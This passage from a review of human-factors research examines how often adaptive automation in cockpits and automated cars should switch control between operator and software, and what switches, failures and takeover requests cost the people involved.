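The researchers report no sample size, scores or statistical tests in this preliminary analysis, so their result is a reason to suspect that frequent switching has a cost, but not enough to estimate its size.

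#### The guideline on short cycles

The same collection opens with Morrison, Cohen and Gluckman's 13 guidelines for designers. The fourth is that relatively short cycles of automation do not harm manual skills. This guideline is based on the 10-minute blocks used by Parasuraman and colleagues, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Hilburn's experiment, in which participants had two-minute automated intervals and up to ten switches in 20 minutes.

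Both findings could be correct. Hilburn and colleagues concluded that cycles can be too short as well as too long. The guideline would be safer if it specified the 10 minutes, because a designer could otherwise read it as approval for cycles of two minutes or less.

The fifth experiment in the series looked at whether it matters if people consent to a handover. This time software watched the gauges. Participants in one group had to take them back for 10 minutes if they had been catching too few failures. A second group had the same rule but could refuse. The third group always took the gauges back in the middle of the experiment. Early results showed no clear advantage for any group, but the researchers had not finished this analysis either. Perhaps a spell of manual work revives people's monitoring whether or not they agreed to it.

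### The work of deciding

Bailey and colleagues also used yoked partners but got the opposite result. They ran two experiments with a version of the task battery in which only the tracking task switched between manual and automatic control, and analysed data from 36 students in each. The students did three 15-minute trials.

In the first experiment, software switched the tracking between manual and automated control for half of the students, based on their brain signals. It measured their engagement by dividing the strength of their fast brain waves (beta) by that of two slower kinds (alpha and theta). It updated this index every two seconds and switched the tracking to keep engagement steady. The automated intervals lasted 10 seconds on average. In the second experiment, half of the students could press the space bar to automate the tracking for 10 seconds whenever they felt their performance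 slipping. In both experiments, the other half got a partner's switching schedule.

| Who set the schedule | Fuel error | Tracking error | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own brain signals | 159.8 | 29.8 | 58.6 |
| Partner's brain signals | 146.3 | 28.1 | 63.3 |
| Own key presses | 182.8 | 33.6 | 73.5 |
| Partner's key presses | 127.7 | 27.2 | 60.5 |

The brain signals made no reliable difference to any of these measures. But students who pressed the key had 43% more fuel error than their partners and rated their workload 13 points higher on the NASA Task Load Index, and both differences were reliable. The difference in tracking error was not reliable.

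Bailey and colleagues concluded that deciding when to automate is a task in itself, because operators have to keep track of their own performance, judge whether help is worth having and then ask for it. This may have been such a burden in their experiment, and not in Hilburn's, because each request turned on automation for only 10 seconds instead of two minutes. Most students had automation for only about 7% of the time, which works out at 19 key presses in 45 minutes. The students who used it for 40% of the time would have pressed the key more than 100 times, whereas nine presses would have given them the same amount of automation in two-minute intervals. Bailey and colleagues also thought that longer intervals, or intervals that operators could end themselves, might have worked better.

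Across the two experiments, students who switched by brain signals rated their workload 20% lower than those who pressed a key. The key pressers' yoked partners, whose switches followed the key pressers' schedules, had almost the same workload as the brain-signal group. The reduction therefore seems to come from not having to decide when to switch, rather than from the use of brain signals.

One result suggested that the timing of switches mattered. After each trial, students recalled the readings on several displays. Those who had scored high on a questionnaire about trusting automation recalled fewer readings when the switches followed a partner's brain signals, but not when the switches followed their own. Each of these subgroups had only about nine students, so the result needs repeating.

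#### Do frequent switchers perform worse?

Among the students who pressed the key, the number of switches accounted for 69% of the variation in tracking error and 29% of the variation in workload. Bailey and colleagues thought the extra responsibility had distracted these students from tracking. But the researchers had told students to ask for automation when their performance slipped, so poor trackers would be expected to press the key more often even if it didn't distract them.

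The researchers left the yoked partners out of this analysis, although their scores are a useful check. The partners had exactly the same numbers of switches. If switching itself had caused most of the variation in tracking error, their errors should have varied almost as widely. In fact the standard deviation was 5.9 for the partners and 17.4 for the key pressers. The switches alone therefore can't have been the main cause. Either deciding made people track badly, or people who tracked badly asked for more help, and the instructions make the second explanation very plausible. It could apply equally to Hilburn's result. (The analysis also counts three trials from each of 18 people as 54 separate results, which makes the relationship look more certain than it is.)

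#### When tired operators choose

Self-chosen switching also relies on operators to recognise when they need help. In another paper in Morrison's collection, Harris, Hancock and Arthur let people automate their tracking during two periods of a 100-minute session. In the first period, those who managed the fuel worst used automation most. By the second, people were tired and the average fuel error had risen from 522 to 1,178 gallons, yet those with the largest errors seldom used automation. Average use fell from 280 to 168 seconds, but people varied too much for that drop to be reliable.

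The researchers also tested a display that forecast how busy the operator would soon be. People reported less workload when they gained the forecast partway through and more when they lost it. They missed an average of 17 gauge faults with the forecast and 30 without it, but this difference was not reliable. Such a forecast might suit operators who choose when to switch control, because it helps them act before they are overloaded.

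### Telling operators or asking them

A compromise between forced and self-chosen switches is to have the system decide when to switch and the operator carry it out. In *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, a report for NASA, Montgomery (2001) tested whether this prevents mode errors.

In the first of two experiments, 17 students kept the water in two simulated reservoirs between an upper and a lower limit. They also clicked a coloured bar whenever it turned red and reset any of four gauges that went too high. Software could take over the gauges, and in some conditions it did so when the student's performance fell below a set level, announcing the change with a tone and a message. Montgomery counted a mode error whenever a student pressed a gauge key while the software was controlling the gauges.

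| Who switched the gauges | Display updates under automation | Mode errors per 100 automated updates |
|---|---|---|
| Student in both directions | 18.7 | 1.4 |
| Computer to automation, student back to manual | 52.9 | 6.1 |
| Computer in both directions | 30.1 | 9.4 |

Students made mode errors least often when they did all the switching and most often when the computer switched in both directions. Montgomery considered whether the computer had switched too often in that condition, but thought it more likely that students lost track of the mode because they took no part in changing it. The report does not give the number of switches, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

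Multiplying the columns in the last two rows of the table gives about 3.2 mode errors per run when students took the gauges back themselves and 2.8 when the computer returned them. The counts are similar, but the second condition had fewer automated updates, so its error rate was higher. This could happen if most mistakes come just after the software takes over, when the student is already reaching for a key. Shorter automated intervals would then raise the error rate even if people were no more confused. The same calculation gives only 0.3 errors per run when students started the automation themselves, so the clearest benefit comes from letting the operator make the switch to automation.

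All of these were the harmless kind of mode error. Montgomery did not separately count how often students left the gauges alone after getting them back. Students missed 13% of gauge events when the computer switched in both directions and 7.5% when they took the gauges back themselves, but in the first case they also had to watch the gauges by hand for longer.

In the second experiment, with 18 students, Montgomery changed the two-way condition. The computer now sounded a tone when it was time to switch in either direction, and the student pressed a key to make the change. If a student ignored the tone, the mode display turned from white to blue, then green, yellow and red. The rate of mode errors no longer differed reliably from the rate in the condition where the computer switched only to automation.

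Montgomery suggested that asking students to make the switch had removed the extra confusion. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. No one in the second experiment had a computer that switched in both directions by itself, so the comparison is between different students doing tasks of slightly different difficulty. Students who made the switches on request also did slightly worse, probably because the software ran the gauges for less of the time. They dealt with 89.5% of gauge events instead of 95.1% and took about a tenth of a second longer to click on the red bar.

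### Army pilots with suggested and forced switches

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested suggestions on more experienced operators, 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours. The pilots did four 10-minute runs on the Army version of the task battery, in which software could take over any of four tasks: tracking, fuel, warning lights and radio. The software scored about 80% of the maximum on most tasks, roughly as well as a novice.

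IMPRINT, the workload model that Rowan used, estimated how busy the pilot was. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the system selected a task to automate, and when it fell below a lower limit, the system selected one to return to the pilot. In voluntary runs, the switch for that task changed colour and the pilot decided whether to make the change. In forced runs, the system made the change and the pilot could not reverse it. In half the runs of each kind, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the limits.

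The researchers paused each run to ask SAGAT questions about the three parts of situation awareness: perception, comprehension and projection. The table gives the average score for each part, out of 1.

| Measure | Forced, no panel | Voluntary, no panel | Forced, panel | Voluntary, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
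| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Radio score (%) | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Pilots had much better comprehension when they made the switches themselves, and they also handled the radio better. Their perception was slightly worse, perhaps because considering each suggestion took their eyes off the displays. All three differences were reliable. A combined analysis of ten workload measures found no reliable difference between voluntary and forced switches, so these pilots did not show the burden of deciding that Bailey's students did. They had less to decide, because the system told them when to switch and which task to switch.

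One of the comprehension questions asked which tasks the software had run during the previous round. Pilots who switched the tasks themselves could answer this more easily, so part of the benefit may come from remembering their own actions. Remembering them helps avoid mode errors, but it doesn't show that the pilots understood the rest of the situation better.

Pilots also spent more of their viewing time on the fuel display while the software managed the fuel if the system had forced the switch (18 to 33%) than if they had chosen it (12 to 14%). Vogl and colleagues took the lower figure as a sign of healthy trust, although pilots' questionnaire answers showed no reliable difference in trust. The lower figure might also be an early sign of complacency. Someone who could be handed the fuel task back at any moment has a good reason to watch the display, and may be better prepared to take over.

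The researchers did not match the switches in one kind of run to those in another, and they do not report how many switches each kind had. Pilots could ignore suggestions, so voluntary runs may have had fewer switches, which could account for some of the benefit. The researchers also did not score the moments after a switch separately.

#### A contradiction about the panel

In the report, pilots multitasked more efficiently with the workload panel (averaging 0.76 to 0.83) than without it (0.62 to 0.64). Their projection scores were also higher with the panel, averaging 0.63 compared with about 0.29. Only comprehension was better without it. Despite these averages, the report recommends hiding the panel during demanding flight, on the grounds that it raised workload, made multitasking less efficient and weakened projection.

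The mistake may have arisen when the researchers reversed the sign of the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload. Until they resolve this, the experiment doesn't justify hiding the panel. The main results on forced and voluntary switches do agree with the averages.

### When the automation fails

A failure gives the operator the least warning. If an alarm sounds, the switch is forced and comes without notice. If there is no alarm, the operator first has to discover that a switch is necessary.

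Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied a planned return to manual work and an unannounced failure in the same people. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students looked after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, they had to diagnose it, order a repair, and control the affected system by hand during the one-minute repair. They also had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and click an icon when it appeared.

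One group of 14 students worked by hand throughout, and three other groups of 14 had an automated aid. The simplest aid diagnosed the fault, the next also listed what to do, and the most automated one did everything once the student had approved the diagnosis. The students worked for five 40-minute blocks, with the aids available only in the middle three.

#### The planned return

After two hours with an aid, students went back to working by hand. They diagnosed faults as accurately as they had in the first block, and faster, probably because of practice. The only sign of an automation deficit was how long oxygen levels stayed outside the safe range during a fault. That time got considerably shorter in the two groups that had carried out the control actions themselves, but slightly longer in the group whose aid had carried them out. The difference was statistically reliable when the researchers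 pooled the first two groups, though they describe the evidence as weak.

The result makes sense if people lose skill only in the parts of a task that they stop doing. With all three aids, students still had to approve each diagnosis, and on average they looked at 93.5% of the readings they needed to check it, so they kept practising diagnosis. Only the group with the most automated aid stopped controlling the oxygen by hand, and it missed two hours of practice that the others had. The deficit is therefore partly a matter of skill and probably lasts longer than a re-entry cost.

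An earlier study with a similar simulation found the reverse. According to Manzey and colleagues, Lorenz and others (2002) compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator objected. After a complete failure, people who had used the more automated aid did better, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. But they also had a fixed time in which to object, and practice had strong effects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the level of automation. Together, the two studies suggest that what people do while the automation is running matters more than how much of the task it covers.

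#### The unannounced failure

Near the end of the fourth block, the aids gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 who worked by hand, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The type of aid made no reliable difference. Six students accepted the wrong diagnosis from the simplest aid, seven from the next and five from the most automated.

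Eleven of these 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. But they spent no more time on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while the students who caught the mistake slowed down. The eleven seem to have looked at the evidence without taking it in. This supports Endsley and Kiris's idea that passive processing is what weakens awareness, and it means a record of where operators look may overstate how ready they are to take over.

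Minutes later, in the final block, the students who had been given aids diagnosed faults by hand as well as they had at the start. They could still do the work when they knew it was theirs, but 43% of them had misdiagnosed a fault when they didn't know that the aid had stopped being reliable. An experimenter who measured only the planned return to manual work would have found almost no problem, despite the serious one during the failure.

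#### Why failures are a poor guide to planned switches

A score after a failure includes the time the operator takes to notice the failure. A planned switch can come with a signal, which removes most of that delay. Counting the whole delay against each planned switch would make short cycles look much worse than they are.

Operators also tend to face a worse situation after a failure than after a planned handover. Automation often fails because something unusual is happening, and an unnoticed fault can get worse. In Manzey's experiment, the planned return came after a short break between blocks, so no one had to take over in the middle of a fault.

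People's experience before a failure also differs from their experience before a scheduled handback. These students had seen the aid diagnose every fault correctly for nearly two hours, so it failed when they had most reason to rely on it. Operators who take a task back every 10 minutes may never come to rely on automation that much. A failure can also change how much people rely on the automation afterwards. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that failures affected reliance on the aid more strongly than a record of correct advice did. A scheduled handback gives operators no similar reason to lose trust.

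For these reasons, the disruption measured after a failure probably overstates how disruptive it is to resume control in a planned switch. Takeover requests in cars fall between the two, since drivers get a signal but may have only a few seconds to respond.

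## Systems that switch back and forth too often

A system that responds to the operator's workload can switch control dozens of times, because each switch changes the workload, whereas a failure of automation usually causes only one switch. The effort of resuming a task can trigger automation again, and this oscillation led Scallen and colleagues to test cycles of a minute or less. They warned that the oscillation could become uncontrollable, and that pilots might find the short automated episodes so distracting that they would turn the system off.

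### A worked example

Suppose a system estimates a pilot's workload on a scale from 0 to 100, using made-up numbers. The pilot's other tasks contribute 35 and tracking adds 20. Resuming the tracking adds 10 more for the first 30 seconds, about as long as the extra effort Rowan detected after a switch lasted. The system checks the total every 10 seconds. It takes over the tracking if the total is above 60 and hands it back if the total is below 60.

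The pilot is tracking comfortably at a workload of 55 when a short radio call raises it to 65, and the software takes over the tracking. At the next check the call has ended and workload is only 35, so the software hands the tracking back. Resuming the task brings workload back to 65, and the software takes over again. Control then changes every 10 seconds, although the pilot could have managed all the work without help. If the other tasks ease to 25 after four minutes, workload after a handback reaches only 55 and the pilot keeps control. By then, one radio call has led to 24 switches.

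A thermostat avoids this problem by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. The software could likewise take over above 60 and hand back only below 40. In this case that changes nothing, because workload during automation is 35. To see how far apart the thresholds need to be, let w be the workload of the other tasks, m the workload of tracking and r the extra effort of resuming. With steady work, the system can oscillate only if both of these are true:

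w + m + r > upper threshold

w < lower threshold

They can't both be true if the gap between the thresholds is at least m + r, which is 30 here. With thresholds of 60 and 30, the software takes over once and hands the task back when the other work eases after four minutes. Control switches only twice, but the pilot spends nearly four minutes away from a task they could have been doing. If the other work had stayed at 35, the pilot would never have got the task back.

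A minimum dwell time instead prevents the software from switching again until a set period has passed. With one threshold and a dwell time of 60 seconds, the software hands the tracking back to the pilot after a minute and then must wait another minute. By then the effort of resuming has passed, workload is 55, and the pilot keeps control. A 20-second dwell time would run out too soon, so it would halve the number of switches without ending the oscillation.

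A dwell time alone does not help if the pilot really is overloaded. If the other tasks add a steady 45 to the workload, the total is always too high when the pilot is tracking manually and always low enough for a handback when the automation is tracking, so control changes every minute indefinitely. Combining a dwell time with separate thresholds solves this. The extra effort of resuming manual control ends before the dwell time does, so the gap between the thresholds only has to cover the workload of tracking itself, and 60 and 40 are far enough apart.

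| Rule | Switches after the radio call | Pilot keeps control from | Switches in 10 minutes of steady overload | Longest wait for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 60 | 24 | 3 min 50 s | 60 | 10 s |
| Thresholds of 60 and 40 | 24 | 3 min 50 s | 1 | 10 s |
| Thresholds of 60 and 30 | 2 | 4 min | 1 | 10 s |
| One threshold, 20-second dwell | 12 | 3 min 40 s | 30 | 20 s |
| One threshold, 60-second dwell | 2 | 1 min | 10 | 60 s |
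| Thresholds of 60 and 40, 60-second dwell | 2 | 1 min | 1 | 60 s |

As the last column shows, a dwell time can leave a pilot who becomes overloaded just after a handback waiting a full minute for help. A button that overrides the dwell time would shorten the wait, but the pilot would have to decide when to press it. Real estimates of workload fluctuate from moment to moment, so the thresholds would need to be further apart than in this example.

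### The moratorium and other ways to slow a system down

In 1995, Scallen and colleagues proposed a minimum dwell time, which they called a "moratorium". They compared it to damping, which engineers use to stop a machine from oscillating. They did not test it or suggest how long it should last. Their experiment used fixed schedules, so the switching could not oscillate.

They recommended the moratorium only within a single task, and left the question of whether it should cover all of an operator's tasks together for later experiments. If a system can automate four tasks and each has its own 60-second moratorium, the operator could still face a switch every 15 seconds.

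In her second experiment with reservoirs and gauges, Montgomery tested another way to make a system switch less readily. Under the first rule, the software took over the gauges, or signalled the student to hand them over, as soon as performance crossed a threshold. Under the second, it did so only after performance had kept getting worse beyond the threshold for two screen updates in a row. The second rule left the gauges automated for an average of 45 updates per run, compared with 57 under the first. Students earned more points with the second rule (1,577 against 1,377), though they dealt with a slightly smaller share of gauge events (91.5% against 93.1%).

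The points exaggerate the benefit, because students earned nothing for gauges that the software reset. When Montgomery adjusted for this, the difference was no longer reliable. She expected the patient rule to cause fewer switches but does not report the number under either rule, so we can't tell from the experiment whether less switching helped.

### Does the allocation ever settle down?

In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, Lagu looked for but did not find a stable division of work in a steady environment. A well-designed system might be expected to find a suitable division under those conditions and keep it.

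Lagu's first experiment compared two triggers for adaptive automation, the operator's performance and the operator's heart rate. It also compared having the software take over a task completely with having it partly transform the task, which generally means making it simpler for the person. Adaptive automation reduced errors overall. But when heart rate triggered a partial transformation, people made nearly 114% more errors than with the other combinations, which did not differ reliably from one another.

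The second experiment tracked the level of automation over time. Lagu found no strong evidence that the level stabilised within 30 minutes, and so could not draw a firm conclusion about which trigger or strategy made it settle sooner. The dissertation did not test a remedy such as a dwell time.

A journal article on this research, *Adaptive function allocation stabilization and a comparison of trigger types* (2013), reports that adaptive automation improved performance by an average of 6% on the main task but did not improve it on the secondary task. The heart-rate trigger caused many more switches than the performance trigger, possibly because the physical effort of using a joystick after a handback pushes the heart rate back towards the level that triggers a switch.

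The article takes the constant changes in the level of automation as a sign that adaptive automation remains useful over longer periods. They could equally be a sign of oscillation, where the system reacts to its own switches rather than to real changes in the operator's needs. Researchers could tell the two apart by holding the task load constant and checking whether each change tends to follow shortly after the previous one.

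### Brain signals and the feedback rule

Researchers at NASA and Old Dominion University deliberately built systems that oscillated between manual and automated control of a tracking task. The systems switched based on the same brain-wave index of engagement that Bailey and colleagues used.

Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, describes two opposite rules for switching a tracking task between a person and software. Under negative feedback, the software takes over when the person's engagement rises and gives the task back when engagement falls. Each switch pushes engagement the other way, which soon triggers another switch. Under positive feedback, the person tracks by hand when engagement rises and the software tracks when it falls. Each switch reinforces the state that caused it, so control should change less often.

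Pope, Bogart and Bartolome had introduced this method in a study of six people, using the amount of switching to choose between possible indices of engagement. They expected a valid index to produce rapid, regular switching under negative feedback and longer, more variable intervals between switches under positive feedback. They therefore treated oscillation as evidence that the measurement worked, although a cockpit designer would consider it a fault.

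Freeman repeated the test with 36 students, 12 for each of three indices. Only one index, which Bailey and colleagues also used, consistently caused more switches under negative feedback, and this effect did not change over three 16-minute trials. Tracking error was slightly lower under negative feedback (11.07 against 12.03), but technical problems left only 18 students with usable tracking scores. Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues (2000) again reported more switching under negative feedback, with the electrodes placed elsewhere on the head.

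Freeman's system responded to whether engagement was rising or falling, not to how high it was, so it could automate the tracking for someone who was barely engaged just because the index had risen slightly. Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, instead compared the index with each person's resting average. They averaged the index over the last 20 seconds and updated it every two seconds. They report that this method had improved performance more than the older one, but Montgomery cites a 1998 comparison in which people tracked better with the older one.

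In an experiment by Prinzel and colleagues, twelve students did a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control based on their brain signals. Over 16 minutes, control switched an average of 69 times under negative feedback (about once every 14 seconds) and 51 times under positive feedback (about once every 19 seconds). The total time in manual control did not differ reliably between the two conditions. So changing only the feedback rule, from positive to negative, raised the number of switches by about a third.

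Control switched 51 times under positive feedback. If each switch had strongly reinforced the state that caused it, control should have stayed in one mode for long stretches. Random variation around the single threshold probably caused many of the switches under both rules, and two thresholds with a gap between them would have prevented some.

#### Frequent switching with good results

Another 12 students got the schedules of partners in the first group, and 12 more got random schedules with a similar number of switches. The table gives each group's average over both feedback rules.

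| What switched the tracking | Tracking error | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| Own brain signals | 8.55 | 63.7 |
| Partner's schedule | 11.06 | 88.0 |
| Random schedule | 10.45 | 88.5 |

Students tracked best when their own signals controlled the switching under negative feedback, even though this caused the most switches. Their partners had the same number of switches without the same benefit, so frequent switching did not by itself improve tracking. The timing of the switches, which came when the students needed them, must have mattered.

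That is a reason not to suppress every rapid switch. A long dwell time would make a system like this steadier but stop it from responding at the right moment. But the benefit may not carry over to more complex work. These students only did a tracking task and counted tones. When Bailey and colleagues gave people several flight tasks at once, switching based on their own brain signals was no better than switching on a partner's schedule.

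### Making each switch smoother

A designer can also reduce oscillation by making handbacks easier. In the worked example, workload passes 60 after a handback only because resuming adds 10 to it. If resuming added less than 5, the oscillation would not start, even with one threshold and no dwell time.

Control engineers use a method called bumpless transfer to smooth the switch between two controllers. Suppose a worker in a chemical plant has a valve 60% open, and the automatic controller about to take over would set it to 35%. An abrupt switch would move the valve by 25 percentage points and disturb the process. Bumpless transfer prevents this by matching the incoming controller's output to the outgoing one's just before the switch.

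Many controllers calculate their output from two terms:

output = K × error + I

The first term responds to the present error, and K sets how strongly. The second term, I, builds up from past errors, which lets the controller correct steadily for a lasting disturbance. If the first term is 10 and I is 25, the output is 35. If the worker's setting is 60, the controller resets I to 50 so that its output is also 60. The valve then stays where it is at the switch, and the controller adjusts it gradually from there.

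When a person takes over, a machine can match the position of the controls in the same way, by leaving the stick or steering wheel where the automation was holding it and removing any force that would pull it away. But it can't reset the person's equivalent of I, their sense of how much steady correction the situation needs and why.

In 1985, an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific, and the autopilot kept turning the control wheel to the left to counter the uneven thrust. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled steeply to the right and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. The wheel was already turned in the correct direction when the captain took over, but he also had to know that the aircraft still needed that correction. A display of how much the autopilot was correcting, and in which direction, could have shown him this.

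Matching the position of the controls does not restore their feel. The drivers Russell and colleagues tested had trouble because the car responded differently to the same movement of the wheel. A smooth handover can also make a switch easier to miss, so designers who remove the jump need to announce the change another way.

### Handing over in steps

A system can return a task to a person in stages, passing through intermediate levels of automation. The software might first do all the tracking, then share it with the pilot, and then leave it to the pilot.

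Suppose the pilot in the worked example first takes back half of the tracking, which adds 10 to the workload instead of 20. If resuming half a task takes half the extra effort, and the software waits for that effort to pass before the next step, workload peaks at 50 after the first step and 60 after the second. It never goes above the threshold, so the software does not take over again. But if each step takes as much extra effort as a full handback, the second peak is 65 and the oscillation can start as before. Either way, the pilot goes through two changes of control instead of one.

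The value of steps therefore depends on whether a small change of level is less disruptive than a large one. *Consequences of shifting from one level of automation to another* (Di Nocera, Lorenz and Parasuraman, 2005) reports an experiment on the effects of such changes and how stable those effects are. Lagu's results are a reason for caution, because the combination with the most errors was one in which the software gave partial help. They do not show that partial help was at fault, since it caused no such problem when performance was the trigger.

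Intermediate levels also give the operator more modes to keep track of. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), O'Hara and Higgins (2020) cite research showing that operators monitor mode changes poorly and often don't know one has happened. Systems with many modes were particularly prone to errors. An intermediate level is therefore more likely to help if the operator can easily see which parts of the task are theirs.

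### What official guidance says

O'Hara and Higgins list the minimum time between changes as one of four basic decisions in designing adaptive automation. They think that many rapid changes would probably confuse operators about who is responsible for what, and advise keeping each arrangement in place long enough to avoid this. They give no figure, and name the minimum time as a question that design standards have not yet addressed. The thresholds for switching are another. (Their review is not binding guidance.)

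The standards they examined deal mostly with what the operator should know about a change:

| Guidance | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| NRC | Defined roles, controls for making changes, advance notice with time to override, the reason for each change, and confirmation afterwards |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Most help when workload is highest, and no automation that starts unexpectedly or when the user may not want it |
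| NASA | Information on the status of the automation, including when its level changes |
| Department of Defense | A means of changing who does what |

None of these sets a limit on how often control may change. The Federal Aviation Administration's advice to help most when workload is highest could even encourage oscillation if a designer applied it with a single threshold.

The ten recommendations in a more recent US Army review, *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), also set no limit on how often a system may change the division of tasks between pilot and automation. The review covers 13 articles that applied adaptive automation in aviation, selected from 2,555 search results spanning a decade of research. Its first general recommendation is to adjust the division of tasks continually according to the pilot's workload, fatigue and awareness.

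The NRC's requirement for advance notice indirectly limits how often a system can switch, because the system must give warning before each change. But a 10-second warning would still allow six switches a minute, more than the four a minute on the fastest schedule that Scallen and colleagues tried with pilots.

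## Taking back the wheel from an automated car

The flight systems described so far could switch control several times a minute. An automated car requests a switch much less often, but its driver may be reading when it does. The engineering body SAE International calls this Level 3, or conditional, automation. The car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver need not watch the road but must respond to a takeover request. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must still monitor it.

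### From the request to the first input

After a takeover request, the driver looks up, puts the other activity aside, takes hold of the wheel and decides what to do. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 papers, identifies two meanings of "takeover time". Some researchers measure it up to the moment the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others measure up to the first deliberate input, usually a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal by more than 10%. Neither definition includes the time the driver then needs to return to normal driving.

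*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies gave 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang (2020), stressed in slides for a later talk, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that the analysis covered how quickly drivers took over, not how well.

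Drivers can take over quickly and still need much longer to drive as well as they normally do. In *Manual takeover and handover of a simulated fully autonomous vehicle*, Morgan, Alford and colleagues (2017) had 31 drivers switch frequently between automated and manual driving in a simulator. The drivers took over in about 2 seconds at 30 to 50 mph. At 20 to 30 mph, some measures of their driving took 15 to 20 seconds to match ordinary manual driving, and at 50 mph their driving did not return to that level.

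### Forty seconds to settle

*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) followed drivers for the first minute after the automation handed back control. The results cover 37 experienced drivers in a moving-base simulator at the University of Leeds, on 88 km of motorway at about 70 mph. On one drive, the automation switched off after six minutes each time. On another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds or more. On both drives, the driver steered for one minute, and the automation then resumed once the car was steady near the middle of its lane.

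For the first 10 seconds after a handback, drivers made few steering corrections and the car's position in the lane hardly varied. Merat and colleagues concluded that, despite this steadiness, drivers had not yet properly resumed control. Between 10 and 15 seconds, steering corrections and variation in lane position rose sharply. They settled only after 35 to 40 seconds, by which time a car at 70 mph has travelled more than a kilometre.

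The 10-second lag is several times longer than the average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found. Eriksson notes in the thesis *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* that the system gave no takeover request before it switched off. This is likely one reason for the difference, since some of the lag may be the time drivers needed to notice that they had control.

#### Was it the timing or the attention?

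Drivers did better when the automation switched off every six minutes than when it switched off because they had looked away. They slowed down less, with an average minimum speed of 29.5 metres per second compared with 26.5. They also made more of the small, quick corrections that keep a car in lane, and looked at the road more steadily. After a handback triggered by looking away, their gaze kept wandering for up to 40 seconds. The difference in lane position was not statistically reliable.

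Merat and colleagues thought the regular handbacks went better because drivers expected them, but inattention under the other system seems at least as good an explanation. That system was designed to return control to drivers who had just spent 10 seconds looking elsewhere, so they started at a disadvantage. The statistical comparison also covers only the first handback of each drive, before drivers could have learned the six-minute rhythm. They could have expected that handback if told the schedule, but the researchers do not report telling them.

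The yoked design that Hilburn and colleagues used with the flight tasks could separate the two. One driver's glances would determine when handbacks happen, and a second driver would get handbacks at the same times, regardless of where the second driver was looking.

By the third time the gaze-based system switched off, about half the drivers had learned to keep the automation running by watching the road, and only one driver triggered the maximum of nine handbacks. The threat of a switch kept these drivers attentive with few actual switches, but drivers who must watch the road all the time lose much of the benefit of a car that drives itself.

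### Why a quick takeover can be a poor one

In the 2013 experiment *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers 5 or 7 seconds' warning of a crash blocking their lane. The drivers, all BMW employees, had been in an automated car at 120 km/h for about 14 minutes and were doing a search task on a screen. The car in front hid the crash until the warning sounded, then swerved away. Drivers could brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, which was free. A separate group encountered the same crash while driving manually, with no warning sound.

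| | Automated, 5 s | Automated, 7 s | Manual, 5 s | Manual, 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed | 15 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| First braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s | – | – |
| First steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s | – | – |
| Average peak acceleration | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers with the shorter warning reacted more than a second sooner, so by takeover time alone they did better. But they braked more often when steering into the free lane would have been enough, and a few stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder. The drivers with 7 seconds used the extra time both to decide and to carry out the manoeuvre. Few people in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so they could have hit a car in their blind spot.

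The acceleration figures combine braking, speeding up and cornering, and a high value means the tyres are closer to losing their grip. The figures did not differ reliably between 5 and 7 seconds. The difference from manual driving was much clearer: drivers coming from automation produced two to three times as much acceleration. Even with 7 seconds, they handled the car more roughly than manual drivers who had only 5. The screen task probably caused part of that difference, because it had taken the drivers' eyes off the road.

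According to Eriksson's thesis, an earlier study by Damböck and others tested warnings of 4, 6 and 8 seconds and found that with 8 seconds of warning, drivers no longer differed significantly from manual drivers. Other researchers then widely adopted warnings of about 7 seconds. But Gold's experiment tested only whether drivers could get past one obstacle, which is possible well before their steering has settled.

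### How long it takes to grasp the traffic

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's seat, including the mirrors. The participants did not steer. Each clip lasted between 1 and 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. When it ended, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked how fast each was going relative to their own.

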